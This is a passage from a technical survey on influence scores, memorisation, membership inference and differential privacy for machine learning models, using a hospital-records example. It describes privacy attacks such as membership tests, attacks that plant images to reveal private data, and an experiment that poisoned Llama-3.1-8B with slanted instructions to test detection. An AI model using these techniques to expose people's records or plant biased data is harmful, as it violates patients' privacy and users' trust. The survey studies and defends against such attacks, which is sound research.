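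Fixing the random seed doesn't necessarily remove the noise. Removing one record can change which batch every later record falls into, and small differences early in training can grow to produce a quite different model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 5,000 images that influence functions had identified as harmful to an image classifier. Choosing the images by their average scores over ten models improved accuracy more than choosing them separately for each seed. They also prove that, under milder conditions than convexity, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function, apart from a component that made little difference in their tests. This better justifies using influence functions on neural networks, but as predictions about a distribution of models.

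Ye and colleagues estimate such a distribution without training any networks. They replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that very wide networks resemble and whose predictions have an exact formula. An analyst can evaluate the formula with and without a record and calculate any distance between the results. For one set of small networks, this took 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 100 hours for retraining. The estimates matched retraining better than those from influence functions or TracIn. The evidence comes from image classifiers, so it gives little indication of how well the substitute would work for a language model trained on hospital notes.

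### Influence as a detection problem

Panda and colleagues define influence by how easily an observer can detect it. Suppose a developer runs the auditor's coin-toss experiment on Alice's record but measures the model's loss on Ben's. The more reliably an observer can infer the coin toss from that loss, the more influence Alice's record has on Ben's prediction. This is a membership test that may use any query, but unlike a privacy guarantee, it concerns only the actual dataset.

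If the observer wrongly says "without" in a share α of the runs that included the record, and wrongly says "with" in a share β of the runs that didn't, the influence is

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta).$$

For example, error rates of 10% and 40% give a μ of about 1.5. The scale is the same as for μ-GDP, but here μ also has a sign, which shows the direction of the effect.

A single number can describe a record's influence only if every decision threshold gives the same μ. Panda and colleagues argue that this approximately holds because training consists of many similar small steps, whose combined trade-off curve approaches the Gaussian one. The steps combine by the same rule as Gaussian privacy budgets, so a record with influence μ in each of k steps has total influence at most |μ|√k. The argument relies on the same kind of central limit approximation that failed for VaultGemma,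 where each sequence took part in only a few steps.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of runs. The f-INE algorithm estimates it from one:

1. Train the model on all the data, and pause at regular intervals.
2. At each pause, draw a batch of other records, add Alice's record, and compute the average similarity between the batch's gradients and the query's gradient.
3. Do the same with another batch that does not contain her record.
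4. Train a second model alongside from a different random start, and subtract its similarity values to remove trends that both models share.
5. At the end, treat the values from steps 2 and 3 as samples from two distributions, compute μ at every threshold, and report the largest in magnitude.

The most important approximation is in step 3. Both models train on all the data, including Alice's record, and the "without" values only leave her record out of the batch used for scoring. Both sets of values therefore reflect whatever the model learned from her record in earlier steps, so comparing them can't show the effect of that learning. The comparison only estimates how a single step on her record affects the query.

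The algorithm also approximates the change in loss with gradient similarity, which is accurate only for small steps, and treats successive values from one run as if they came from independent runs. Choosing the largest μ across thresholds biases the result away from zero. For example, a threshold exceeded by one of 100 "with" values and four of 100 "without" values gives a μ of 0.58, though that difference could easily happen by chance.

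Panda and colleagues tested the method on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it on a set of ordinary instructions plus 50 that subtly disparaged Joe Biden and 50 that subtly disparaged abortion. The model then gave more negative answers on both subjects. The 20% of instructions with the highest f-INE scores included more than 60% of the Biden instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. Over the whole dataset, f-INE scores also varied 64% less than LESS scores between three random seeds, relative to their size.

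One planted instruction asked for a story about Biden's childhood, and the response ended negatively. The average gradient similarity was almost the same with and without the instruction in the batch, so LESS gave it a low score. Its f-INE score was 2.64 because the two sets of values had very different extremes. This shows the benefit of comparing whole distributions, but the definition of μ requires two normal curves of equal width, and these values didn't follow them. The score also doesn't measure influence over the whole run. If the instruction had that much influence in each of the 15 passes through the data, the bound would be 2.64 × √15, or about 10, which is too high to rule anything out.

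The test supports using f-INE to decide which records a person should inspect. The original dataset has 1,000 instructions, so the top 20% is a little over 200. About 30 of those were Biden instructions, and the rest, roughly six in seven, were something else. The planted instructions also worked as a group, and removing one would have left 49 others with the same slant. The test therefore shows that f-INE can find members of an influential group, but it doesn't show that f-INE can measure the effect of one record.

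### Memorisation from saved checkpoints

Lesci and colleagues estimate memorisation in a specific model, without retraining, by a method that economists use to evaluate policies. *Difference-in-differences* compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group over the same period. Here the treated group is a batch of training text, and the untreated group is text held out of training. If Ȳ is the average log-likelihood that the model assigns to a group, g the step that used the batch and c a later checkpoint, then

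$$\hat\tau_{g,c}=\big[\bar Y_c(\text{batch})-\bar Y_{g-1}(\text{batch})\big]-\big[\bar Y_c(\text{held out})-\bar Y_{g-1}(\text{held out})\big].$$

Suppose the average log-likelihood of a batch rises from −5,200 to −5,150, while the held-out text's rises from −5,210 to −5,175. General improvement accounts for 35 points, and the other 15 are memorisation. The calculation assumes that, without training on the batch, the model would have improved as much on it as on the held-out text, and that training has no effect before it happens. The two groups can start at different levels.

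Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints and a public data order. They followed 16,300 text sequences through 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorised more and retained it longer, and the smallest, with 70 million parameters, retained nothing detectable. Memorisation right after a batch was strongest early in training, when the learning rate was high, but much of it had faded by the end of the first pass through the data. At that point, memorisation was strongest for the last batches. Lesci and colleagues suggest putting text that a model shouldn't memorise in the earlier batches. An earlier study of Pythia found no such effect of order, possibly because it measured memorisation differently.

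The method needs saved checkpoints, the order of the data and comparable held-out text, all of which a cooperative developer could supply. But it estimates only the average memorisation across a group of sequences. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so each estimate covers a group of 1,000 batches, from which the team sampled about 100 sequences. A group with no detectable memorisation could still contain a few sequences that the model has strongly memorised. A hospital could therefore use the method to test whether its model still retains last year's notes on average, but it couldn't test for Alice's notes in particular.

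### Checks to demand before relying on a score

A score from a single run is weak evidence about the influence of Alice's record. An auditor should ask for scores from several runs with different seeds, along with their average and spread. If her record is among the hundred most influential in one run and in the middle of the ranking in the next, the developer can say little about its influence. If the dispute is about one deployed model, the auditor also needs to know whether the scores came from that model or from others trained the same way.

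The developer should also retrain without some of the records and compare the results with the predictions. A single record's effect is often too small to detect, so it helps to remove groups of records as well. Feldman and Zhang did this for CIFAR-100 by removing all the training images they had identified as highly influential. Over 100 runs, accuracy on the test images predicted to depend on them fell from 72% to 45%, while overall accuracy fell only from 76% to 74%. The linear datamodelling score, a common benchmark for attribution methods, also compares predictions with retrained models. But Zhang, Deng and colleagues point out that it can't show whether the attribution scores are right for one particular model.

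Planted records provide a test with known answers. They should resemble the disputed record, because obvious errors are too easy to find. When Panda and colleagues mislabelled 20% of a set of handwritten digits, f-INE and TracIn were almost equally good at finding the errors, although they differed greatly in consistency. For a hospital model, the auditor could write fictitious discharge notes, include a random half of them in training, and score them all. Gradient methods will give a score even to a note that the model never trained on. If the notes left out of training score as high as those included, the method can't distinguish a record that changed the model from one that could have changed it but didn't.

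## Where the guarantee, the test and the influence score agree and differ

P is the distribution of results with Alice's record, and Q is the distribution without it. Differential privacy limits the difference between P and Q for every dataset and every person. The best possible membership test uses all of that difference to detect one record in one dataset, while an influence score measures the difference in one chosen output.

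For a μ-GDP procedure and any output h between 0 and 1, this gives a chain of inequalities:

$$\big|\mathbb E_P[h]-\mathbb E_Q[h]\big|\;\le\;\max_E\,\big|P(E)-Q(E)\big|\;\le\;2\Phi(\mu/2)-1 .$$

The left-hand side is the record's average influence on h. The middle term is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference that the record makes to the probability of any event E. If E is the event that a test flags Alice, the difference in its probability is the test's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, so the middle term is also the advantage of the best possible test. The right-hand side is the limit that the privacy budget sets, which is tanh(ε/2) under pure ε-DP.

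*TRAP* (2026) similarly describes both attacks on language models and definitions of memorisation as comparisons between the probability a model gives to a text and a reference value, with attacks adding a decision rule.

### One example, three measurements

Suppose a hospital records the share of prescribed doses that each of 100 patients took. It publishes the average after adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Replacing one patient's value can change the average by at most 0.01, so the release satisfies 1-GDP for every patient. Alice took all her doses (1.0), and Ben took half of his (0.5). To measure a record's effect, the hospital replaces its value with a default of 0.5.

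Replacing Ben's record does not change the true average, so P and Q are identical. The hospital used his record, but nobody can do better than guess whether it did. Replacing Alice's record lowers the true average from, say, 0.505 to 0.500. This drop is half a standard deviation of the noise, so P and Q are normal curves with means 0.5 standard deviations apart.

| | Limit for everyone | Alice | Ben |
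|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the expected average | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Separation of P and Q | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total variation distance | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Detection rate at 5% false positives | 26% | 13% | 5% |
| Total variation distance without noise | no limit below 1 | 1 | 0 |

The guarantee allows twice Alice's separation because it also covers replacing a 0 with a 1. Her detection rate of 13% assumes a tester who knows the other 99 values, and a less informed tester would do worse.

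Alice's influence depends on which output is measured. Her record changes the expected average by 0.005. Suppose the hospital earns a bonus if the published figure exceeds 0.5025. The probability of the bonus is 60% with her value and 40% with the default, so her influence on it is 0.20. This equals the total variation distance between the distributions of the published figure with her value and with the default, so she can't have a larger average influence on any other output between 0 and 1.

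If the hospital leaves out the noise, Alice's influence on the average is still 0.005. But the published figure is now exactly 0.505 or 0.500, so the test is always right and no finite μ describes the release. Ben's record still makes no difference to the figure, but he loses his guarantee too, because the figure would have revealed any other value in his record.

The separation also depends on the default. With a default of 0, Alice's separation would be 1.0 and Ben's would be 0.5. A claim that a record had no effect is therefore incomplete without the default used in its place.

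### Which conclusions carry over

A small privacy budget rules out both an effective membership test and a large average influence on a bounded output. If there is such an influence, it proves that some membership test works.

*Why Train More?* (Choi, Tople and colleagues, 2023) proves the link between memorisation and membership using a simple test that flags a record as a training member whenever the model labels it correctly. The test's advantage, which is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, equals the record's memorisation score. In the earlier example of a readmission model, 90% of the models trained on Alice's record predicted her outcome correctly, and 30% of the others did. The test therefore has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, so its advantage is 0.6, the same as her memorisation score.

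Those two rates also give a lower bound on the privacy budget, ε. The models wrongly predict her outcome 70% of the time without her record and 10% of the time with it, a ratio of seven. If the developer claimed pure ε-DP, ε would have to be at least ln 7, or about 1.9, ignoring sampling error. The models used to compute a memorisation score can therefore also be used to audit a privacy claim, provided that the developer trained them with the private procedure.

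However, this simple test isn't good evidence in an individual case, even with a high score. A correct prediction only triples the odds that the model trained on Alice's record, and a court probably wouldn't accept a 30% false positive rate.

A record can have a memorisation score of zero and still be detectable. If a model always predicts the outcome of a routine case correctly, whether or not it was trained on that case, the score is zero. But training on the case may make the model slightly more confident, and a test that uses its confidence could detect this. A record can also be undetectable in one dataset, as Ben's is, even if the procedure offers no privacy guarantee.

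### How closely the measurements track each other

Choi and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits mixed with a small number of unusual images, and ran LiRA at a false positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA found 52% of the unusual images when they were randomly chosen photographs of house numbers, and all of them when they were only photographs with memorisation scores above 0.8. Scores from standard outlier detectors were a poorer guide to exposure than memorisation scores, with a rank correlation of at most 0.55.

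Part of this agreement is built in, because LiRA and the usual estimate of memorisation rely on the same kind of training runs. Choi and colleagues note that LiRA's published code in effect estimates memorisation and then applies a statistical test.

Other tests agree much less well. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, compared seven tests with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores for CIFAR-100. Four of the tests use the model's output on a record without adjusting for how difficult that record is. These tests were less likely to detect an image the more strongly models memorised it. Memorised images tend to be difficult, and their loss can stay high even after training. The three tests that adjust for difficulty were more likely to detect the strongly memorised images.

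This difference barely showed in overall accuracy. A classifier without the adjustment correctly labelled 76.5% of images as members or non-members, and a test with it 76.4%. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier found 0.3% of members and the adjusted test found 19%. A negative result from a simple loss test therefore gives very little information about the patients most at risk.

A change in the model's design can also raise influence and detectability together. *Batch normalisation*, a common technique, rescales a network's internal values within each batch. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (Doan, Gu and Alouani, 2026) compared image classifiers trained with and without it. With it, mislabelled images more consistently had a high influence on the model's predictions for them, and LiRA's area under the curve was roughly three to five percentage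 points higher.

In linear regression, a record's effect on its own loss depends on how unusual it is and how hard it is to predict. Dorseuil and colleagues show that, in large samples, the best loss-based test can detect some records better than others only because of differences in these same two properties. Their shortcut for neural networks is therefore an influence-function estimate.

The link is much weaker for reproduced text. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), an earlier version of Hayes and colleagues' study, found no correlation between extraction and the success of membership tests.

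### Many copies, little individual effect

A model can reproduce a text even when no single copy of it had much effect. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on 1,500 questions and answers. A thousand of these were unique. The other 500 came from 100 questions, each paired with its original answer and four copies of that answer with one token changed. The team trained 1,000 models on random halves of the data and measured how much including a record in training lowered the model's loss on that record.

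| | Unique records | Records with near copies |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a record on its own loss | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the original (0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence on the record ÷ second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Records with near copies had about a third as much effect on their own loss as records without them, but the model's answers were five times as similar to the originals. The real contrast is probably larger, because about one in sixteen of the models that left out a given version also left out the other four.

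The last row of the table gives a practical way to find copies, because records with almost the same influence on a query are probably copies of each other. In CIFAR-10, Meeus and colleagues found an image whose influence on itself was 0.6680, and a near-identical image had an influence of 0.6681.

Researchers disagree about whether a duplicated record's low influence score is a defect. *SoK*, a survey of research on memorisation (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), reports an argument that the score is correct, because leave-one-out influence is meant to support causal statements about one record, and removing one of many copies changes little. This is a fair defence, but the developer would have to remove all the copies together to measure their joint effect.

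### Text that was not in the data

Extraction looks at what a model does after training, which is a draw from P. It provides no measurement of Q. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, supplied the missing comparison:

1. They trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text.
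2. They searched the training documents for openings that a model could complete word for word, producing the next 25 tokens from the first 25. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, there were about 152,000.
3. They deleted these 50-token passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.
4. They tested the new model on the deleted passages.

When the team deleted only exact matches, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. That fell to about 1% when the team deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage. For each completed passage that the team looked up in the original data, they found near copies that had escaped the filter. Under the strictest filter, the passages that the models could still complete were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The team found no case in which a model had creatively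 composed the missing text.

Boilerplate probably accounts for many such cases. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-deletion experiment with OLMo 2 1B and notes that many of the passages the model had memorised were software licences and similar text.

Liu and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately. They took a recent text of about 1,000 characters, made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of it and fine-tuned models on them. In one test, they replaced about half of the tokens at random, and even a model with half a billion parameters learned to complete the original word for word. A developer could therefore truthfully say that a search of the training data finds no match for a text, even when the data contains all the information needed to reconstruct it.

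Extraction can still be useful evidence about people despite the 40% figure, because an unusual paragraph from Alice's discharge letter is not boilerplate. But if a model reproduces the paragraph, we can't tell from that alone which document the model learned it from, or whether deleting the hospital's copy would have stopped the model from reproducing it.

### The same ε with different memorisation

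Two models with the same privacy budget can differ greatly in what they memorise. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on emails from the energy company Enron, and Llama 2 models on profiles of invented authors. They varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate (how far the parameters move in each step), and adjusted the noise to keep ε and δ the same. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in performance. In one test, they asked the Llama models which genre each invented author wrote in. At ε = 8, some of these models answered correctly for more than 80% of them, and others for almost none.

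Both outcomes are consistent with the guarantee. An ε of 8 allows one record to shift an average by up to 0.999, so almost any memorisation score is possible. In this test, the team had also quadrupled the dataset by paraphrasing it, so several records revealed the same author's genre. The guarantee for those records together was even weaker than for one record.

The learning rate had the strongest association with memorisation, but it isn't used to calculate the privacy budget. The calculation assumes an observer who sees the noisy gradient of every step, and how far the parameters then move doesn't affect what that observer can learn. It can greatly affect what someone can learn from the finished model alone. For example, with a learning rate close to zero, training would hardly change the model, whatever its ε.

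Auditing didn't explain the differences either. Hu and colleagues planted canaries in the training data and calculated a lower bound on ε for each model. The rank correlation between these bounds and measured memorisation was only −0.13, while their correlation with the models' general performance was −0.71. Results were similar when the team used the most exposed secret instead of the average. They leave open whether the audit was too weak to find the true privacy loss or whether that loss is unrelated to the memorisation they measured.

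They warn regulators against testing one model at a certain ε and then approving every model with the same or a smaller ε, since a model with a stricter budget might still memorise more than the one tested. The warning is sound for large budgets but weaker for small ones, because ε = 0.5 caps a single record's memorisation score at 0.24 for any learning rate. In the experiments, the team calculated ε for Poisson sampling but trained on shuffled batches, so the true budgets may have been higher than stated, and perhaps not equal.

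When several settings give the same ε and adequate performance, a hospital can still use the findings to choose between them. A lower learning rate usually meant less memorisation, even with proportionally more training. Larger batches with fewer steps also usually meant less memorisation when the learning rate and amount of computation were the same.

### Removing the most exposed records

A developer who deletes the most exposed records to protect people may expose others that had been safe. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) showed this on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They used LiRA to rank 50,000 images by exposure, removed the 5,000 most exposed and trained new models on the rest. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, LiRA had originally identified 1.5% of all members, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 images that remained. After retraining, it identified 0.6% of those 45,000.

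Chance doesn't explain the result, because the exposure scores from one half of the team's 200,000 models had a correlation of 0.9998 with those from the other half. Removing 5,000 random images instead left the test about as effective as before. The likely cause is that some exposed images had made similar ones harder to detect. In one case, removing ten carefully chosen images raised the test's accuracy on another image from 66% to 81%. Even for ten images that the test could hardly detect at first, removing 25 others for each raised the test's average advantage from 0.02 to 0.14.

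This can't happen in the adherence example, because the effect of Alice's value depends only on its distance from the default, no matter who else is in the data. In a neural network, the effect of a record depends on its neighbours, so memorisation scores and membership results apply only to the dataset that produced them. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker could exploit this by choosing which records to have deleted.

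A DP guarantee still holds after records are deleted because it applies to every possible dataset. But if a hospital releases both the old model and the retrained one, the privacy budgets add up for the remaining patients, whose records were used to train both.

The effect of duplicates on a membership test depends on whether the copies are included separately or together. If each copy's inclusion is a separate decision, a copy that was left out can still look like a member because another copy was included. For five CIFAR-10 images, removing one or two duplicates raised the test's advantage by an average of 42 percentage points. But nobody can hide a record by duplicating it, because those copies would be included or left out together, and a tester can distinguish two copies from none more easily than one.

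### Direction and target

An influence score has a sign and applies to a particular output, while ε has no sign and isn't tied to any one output. Suppose Carla took none of her doses, so her value in the adherence example is 0. Her record lowers the average by 0.005, and Alice's raises it by the same amount. The two records are equally easy to detect. If the hospital replaces both values with the default, their influences cancel out and the average doesn't change, but the guarantee for the pair still weakens to μ = 2 because privacy loss only accumulates.

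Negative influence also occurs in trained models, where Meeus and colleagues found that some records made the model worse at predicting others. For a hospital, the sign of a record's influence may matter more than its size, since a record that makes predictions for similar patients less accurate calls for a different response from one that improves them.

The target matters for a similar reason. Usynin and colleagues note that a mislabelled record and a correct record of a rare case can both strongly influence their own predictions. Only their influence on predictions for other records distinguishes them, because the rare case helps the model with similar patients. A membership test could detect both records but not show which was useful.

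Someone who only wants to detect a record has less need to search for the right query. Ye and colleagues looked for the query that reveals most about a record. In the statistical models they used in place of neural networks, that query was the record itself, and in real networks it was the record or a slightly altered version of it. An analyst who wants to know what the record changed for other patients has to choose which patients to check, because a score of zero for its effect on Ben doesn't show its effect on Carla.

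The table shows what each tool can establish. For differential privacy, a positive result is a valid proof with a small privacy budget, and a negative result is a large budget or no guarantee.

| Question | Tool | Scope | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much could one person's data change the result? | Differential privacy | Every pair of neighbouring datasets | No test or bounded average can exceed the limit for one unit | A large effect is possible, but may not have occurred |
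| Was this record used? | Membership test | One record and one model | The model probably trained on the record or a close copy, if the false positive rate is valid for that record | This test found no trace, but the record may have been used |
| Does the model depend on this record to get it right? | Memorisation score | One record, given the rest of the data | The record changes its own prediction, so some test can detect it | Copies may hide the effect, or the model may have found the record easy |
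| What did the record change? | Influence score, checked by retraining | One record and one output, given the rest of the data | Without the record, the output would differ on average in the stated direction | This output barely depends on the record, but others may |
| Can the model reproduce this text? | Extraction | One text, prompt and sampling method | The data probably contained the text, a close copy or its pieces, unless the text is predictable | This attempt failed, but the text may still be detectable or extractable |

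## Releasing influence scores without exposing the people in the data

A hospital that has measured how patients' records influenced its model may want to share the results. A doctor might ask which earlier patients most affected a prediction, or a patient might ask how much her own record mattered. Each answer releases more information computed from the records, and it can expose people even if the model doesn't.

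Lists of influential records leak most directly. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models*, studied a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital within 30 days. For any patient entered as a query, an explanation listed the training records that most influenced the prediction. When the researchers entered patients from the training data, 34% came first in their own list and 77% were in the top ten. Anyone with a copy of Alice's record could enter it and look for it in the list. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), a later version of the paper, points out that a match cannot be a false positive, because the list contains only training records.

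An outsider can recover patient records without already having one. In one test, 1,000 random queries, each revealing ten records, recovered about 3% of the hospital data, and queries that resembled real patients recovered far more. Explanations that list influential features instead of records leak less directly, though *DeepLeak* (2026) reports that the default settings of these explanation methods can expose far more than earlier studies had found.

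Even a single score can leak information about other records, because it depends on them. In the earlier example, the leave-one-out effect of Alice's record was 0.6 if the data contained no near copy of it and zero if there was one. If Alice knows that Ben's record would be almost identical to hers, she can tell from her own score whether his is in the data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold KNN-Shapley*, tested a similar attack on Shapley values for a simple classifier. Its AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 across nine datasets and was mostly below 0.65. They do not claim that their attack is the best possible.

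### Why a private score cannot be reliable

Suppose the hospital publishes Alice's score with a guarantee of ε = 1, and a reader wants to know whether the score is high or low. Consider two datasets that differ only in her entry, one containing her unusual record, with a high score, and the other a routine record with a score near zero. A reader who could reliably tell which score she had could also tell these neighbouring datasets apart, which the DP guarantee rules out.

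If a person's record is equally likely to be in the data or not, someone who reads the released scores and guesses which is true will be wrong at least 27% of the time at ε = 1. At ε = 4, the minimum error falls to 2%, which offers little protection.

No algorithm can avoid this, but the argument applies only to facts that depend mainly on one protected record. A private release can still be accurate about facts that depend on many people, or mainly on the recipient's own record.

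### What makes the noise so large

In practice, the noise is often far larger than this argument requires. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) traces the problem to how each family of methods computes its scores.

Influence functions multiply a record's gradient by the inverse of the loss curvature. In a small network that Fu and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, most curvature values lay between −0.01 and 0.01. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the inverse makes a gradient 1,000 times larger. Most records therefore had scores close to zero, while a few unusual ones had enormous scores. Adding enough noise to hide the largest possible score also obscures all the ordinary ones.

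The usual remedy, *damping*, adds a constant λ to the curvature. This limits the enlargement to 1/λ, but only if the curvature is never negative, and typical values of λ still allow a factor of 10 to 1,000. Clipping doesn't solve the problem either, because a low limit makes the most influential records look alike and a high limit requires too much noise for the rest.

Shapley values give a lot of weight to tiny subsets of the data, in which a single record can change the model completely. Fu and colleagues flipped one label in another set of handwritten digits and recalculated the values. With several standard estimation methods, the largest change was almost five times the size of an average value. The worst case could be larger, since they tried only one kind of change. Averaging reduces one record's effect less than it does in an ordinary mean, because each record appears in half of all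 subsets and can affect everyone else's value.

Methods that follow the path of training accumulate exposure because each step they add up used private data. TRAK and similar methods also use a curvature estimate computed from the whole dataset, so even a score for one record depends on everyone's data.

### A score for the record's owner

The hospital could tell only Alice her score. She already knows her own record, so the score can depend on it freely, and the guarantee needs to protect only the other patients. Computer scientists call this guarantee *joint differential privacy* if it holds even when other patients pool their scores to learn about one person.

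TracIn can provide this protection if the hospital trains the model with DP-SGD. The usual privacy budget already covers every checkpoint, and Alice's score requires only those checkpoints, her own record and a query, so calculating it uses no more of the other patients' budget. The hospital can use the same checkpoints to score every patient who asks, but it then can't claim a stronger guarantee that assumes the checkpoints stay secret.

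To measure the loss of accuracy, Fu and colleagues trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without privacy noise. The table shows how many of the 100 highest-scoring training images for each test image were the same in both cases. The second method also accounts for some curvature, in a form that needs no further access to other people's records.

| Budget of the private model | TracIn | Second-order method |
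|---|---|---|
| ε = 68 | 52 | 39 |
| ε = 7 | 46 | 41 |
| ε = 4 | 47 | 41 |

About half of the top 100 records changed, but privacy may not be the only reason, since the overlap hardly depended on the privacy budget. The study includes no figure for the overlap between two ordinary runs with different random seeds. In Panda and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, two such runs shared about 72 of 100 records under TracIn. Private training only slightly reduced accuracy at finding mislabelled images, which was an easier task.

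A TracIn score also depends on the query's gradient, so a score for her influence on Ben's prediction would reveal something about Ben. The hospital can safely tell her how her record affected results on public or synthetic test cases. Fu and colleagues list private queries as an open problem.

Alice's own protection ends if she shares her score, for example because an insurer demands it. The hospital can't publish all its patients' scores under this guarantee, because each score is computed from a patient's raw record without added noise. Fu and colleagues know of no efficient method for publishing such a list privately.

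### An average for a group

An average over many patients can be public, and the noise is easy to calculate. Suppose the hospital trains its model at μ = 1 and uses the private checkpoints to compute TracIn scores for the 400 patients of one clinic on a public test set. It clips every score to lie between −C and C. Once the checkpoints are fixed, replacing Alice's record changes only her own score, by at most 2C, so the average over n patients changes by at most 2C/n. The noise therefore needs a standard deviation of

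$$\sigma=\frac{2C}{n\,\mu_{\text{release}}} .$$

With C = 1, n = 400 and a budget of 0.5 for the release, σ is 0.01, so an average influence of 0.05 would be easy to distinguish from the noise. Together, the model and the average satisfy 1.12-GDP. Publishing Alice's score on its own with the same budget would require σ = 4, even though the score can't exceed 1.

The calculation depends on the private checkpoints. With ordinary influence functions or Shapley values, replacing Alice's record could change all 400 scores and shift their average by up to 2. The noise would again have to be 4, so averaging would not reduce it.

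Unlike a score for the owner, a noisy average protects every patient, including Alice, from any reader. The hospital could publish one for each of its clinics without weakening any patient's privacy guarantee, as long as no patient belongs to two of them. If it groups patients by diagnosis instead, replacing a record can also change the size of a group, and the calculation has to allow for that. The average can show that a clinic's records improved the model, but not whether Alice's did.

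### A value based on nearby records

A third option is to value records with a simpler model that limits each record's effect by design. Wang and colleagues consider a data marketplace, such as one created by the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, where companies pay for patients' records and the platform must set a fair price.

A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts a patient's outcome from the most similar training records. The usual version takes a fixed number of neighbours, so adding one record can push another out and change many Shapley values. Wang and colleagues instead count every record within a fixed distance of the test case. A record's Shapley value then depends on the other records only through three counts: the total, the number within that distance, and the number of those with the same outcome as the test case.

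Adding or removing one patient changes each count by at most one, so the three together have a sensitivity of √3. For μ = 1, each count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 1.7, which hardly matters if there are 200 neighbours. Further test cases use more of the budget. With 100 of them and a total of μ = 1, the simple composition rule raises the noise to about 17 per count, although sampling the data at random can reduce it. (The noise formula printed in the paper omits the usual factor of 2 under the square root, so a hospital should calculate the noise with a numerical accountant.)

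Wang and colleagues tested whether the private values could identify mislabelled records. On the three datasets in their main comparison, the AUC was 0.82 to 0.93 at ε = 0.1. When they added noise directly to the usual nearest-neighbour Shapley values, the AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing.

The noisy counts satisfy DP, so the platform could publish them. Each patient's value combines those counts with the patient's own record and should go only to that patient. Patients who compare their values learn nothing beyond what the counts already allow, because the platform uses the same noise for everyone.

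This method is a sensible way to set a payment or check data quality, but it values a record's contribution to a nearest-neighbour classifier. If the hospital has deployed a neural network, Alice's value doesn't show how her record changed that network. The measure of similarity can also leak information about patients. Developers often compute it from a neural network's internal representation of each record, and if that network was trained on the same patients' records without DP, the guarantee for the counts doesn't cover this leak.

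### Private data that only guided the selection

In all these cases, the training records were private and the query could be public. Developers sometimes reverse this. A hospital with a few hundred scans may have too little data to train a good model, so it uses the scans to pick the most relevant images from a huge public collection and trains only on those images. The method looks private because the model isn't trained on the hospital's own scans.

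Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) show in *Curation Leaks* that it isn't. They used six image collections, including one of medical images, as stand-ins for private data, and selected from 12.8 million public images in two ways. *Nearest-neighbour selection* scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image. *TRAK-based selection* scores each public image by its estimated influence on the model's performance, averaged across all the private images. The attacker knows the public collection, the selection method and a list of candidates, and tries to find out which candidates were in the private set.

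The scores leaked most. With 1,000 private images from CIFAR-10, attacks on the scores detected 98% of the private images under nearest-neighbour selection and all of them under TRAK, at a false positive rate of 1%. With larger private sets, TRAK's averaging diluted each image's effect, and most attacks did little better than chance. That protection isn't dependable, because in one of the paper's appendix experiments with about 25,000 private images, an attack that solved directly for each image's contribution still had an AUC of about 0.94.

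An attacker who saw only which public images the developer had selected could still identify private images under nearest-neighbour selection, but hardly any under TRAK. The risk under nearest-neighbour selection was very uneven because each public image's score depends only on the private image closest to it. Private images that are the closest match are badly exposed, while the others, which made up 98% of the medical collection, have no effect on the scores.

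Deleting the exposed images left others more vulnerable, as in the earlier work on the privacy onion effect. In one test, the most vulnerable 5% of private images had determined the scores of 31% of the public collection. Once these were removed, other images became the closest matches, and more than 80% of the private images became more vulnerable.

Wahdany and colleagues attacked the finished model by assuming that the attacker could plant a few images in the public collection. They chose images that the selection would probably pick only if a particular private image was present, and that would leave a recognisable trace in a model trained on them. Under nearest-neighbour selection, the attack detected up to 21% of private images at a 1% false positive rate. Under TRAK, it worked even better when the private set was small, but weakened as the set grew. For these results, they checked only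 whether the selection had picked the planted images, because training a model for every test would have taken too much computation. They confirmed separately that five planted images leave a detectable trace among a million training images.

### Adding noise to the selection

Wahdany and colleagues also built DP versions of both methods, and one that compares public images with the *average* private image. The table shows the share of private images that attacks on the scores detected at a 1% false positive rate. Guessing would detect 1%.

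| Stated ε | Nearest neighbour | Average private image | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 98.4% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 100 | 5.4% | 1.6% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

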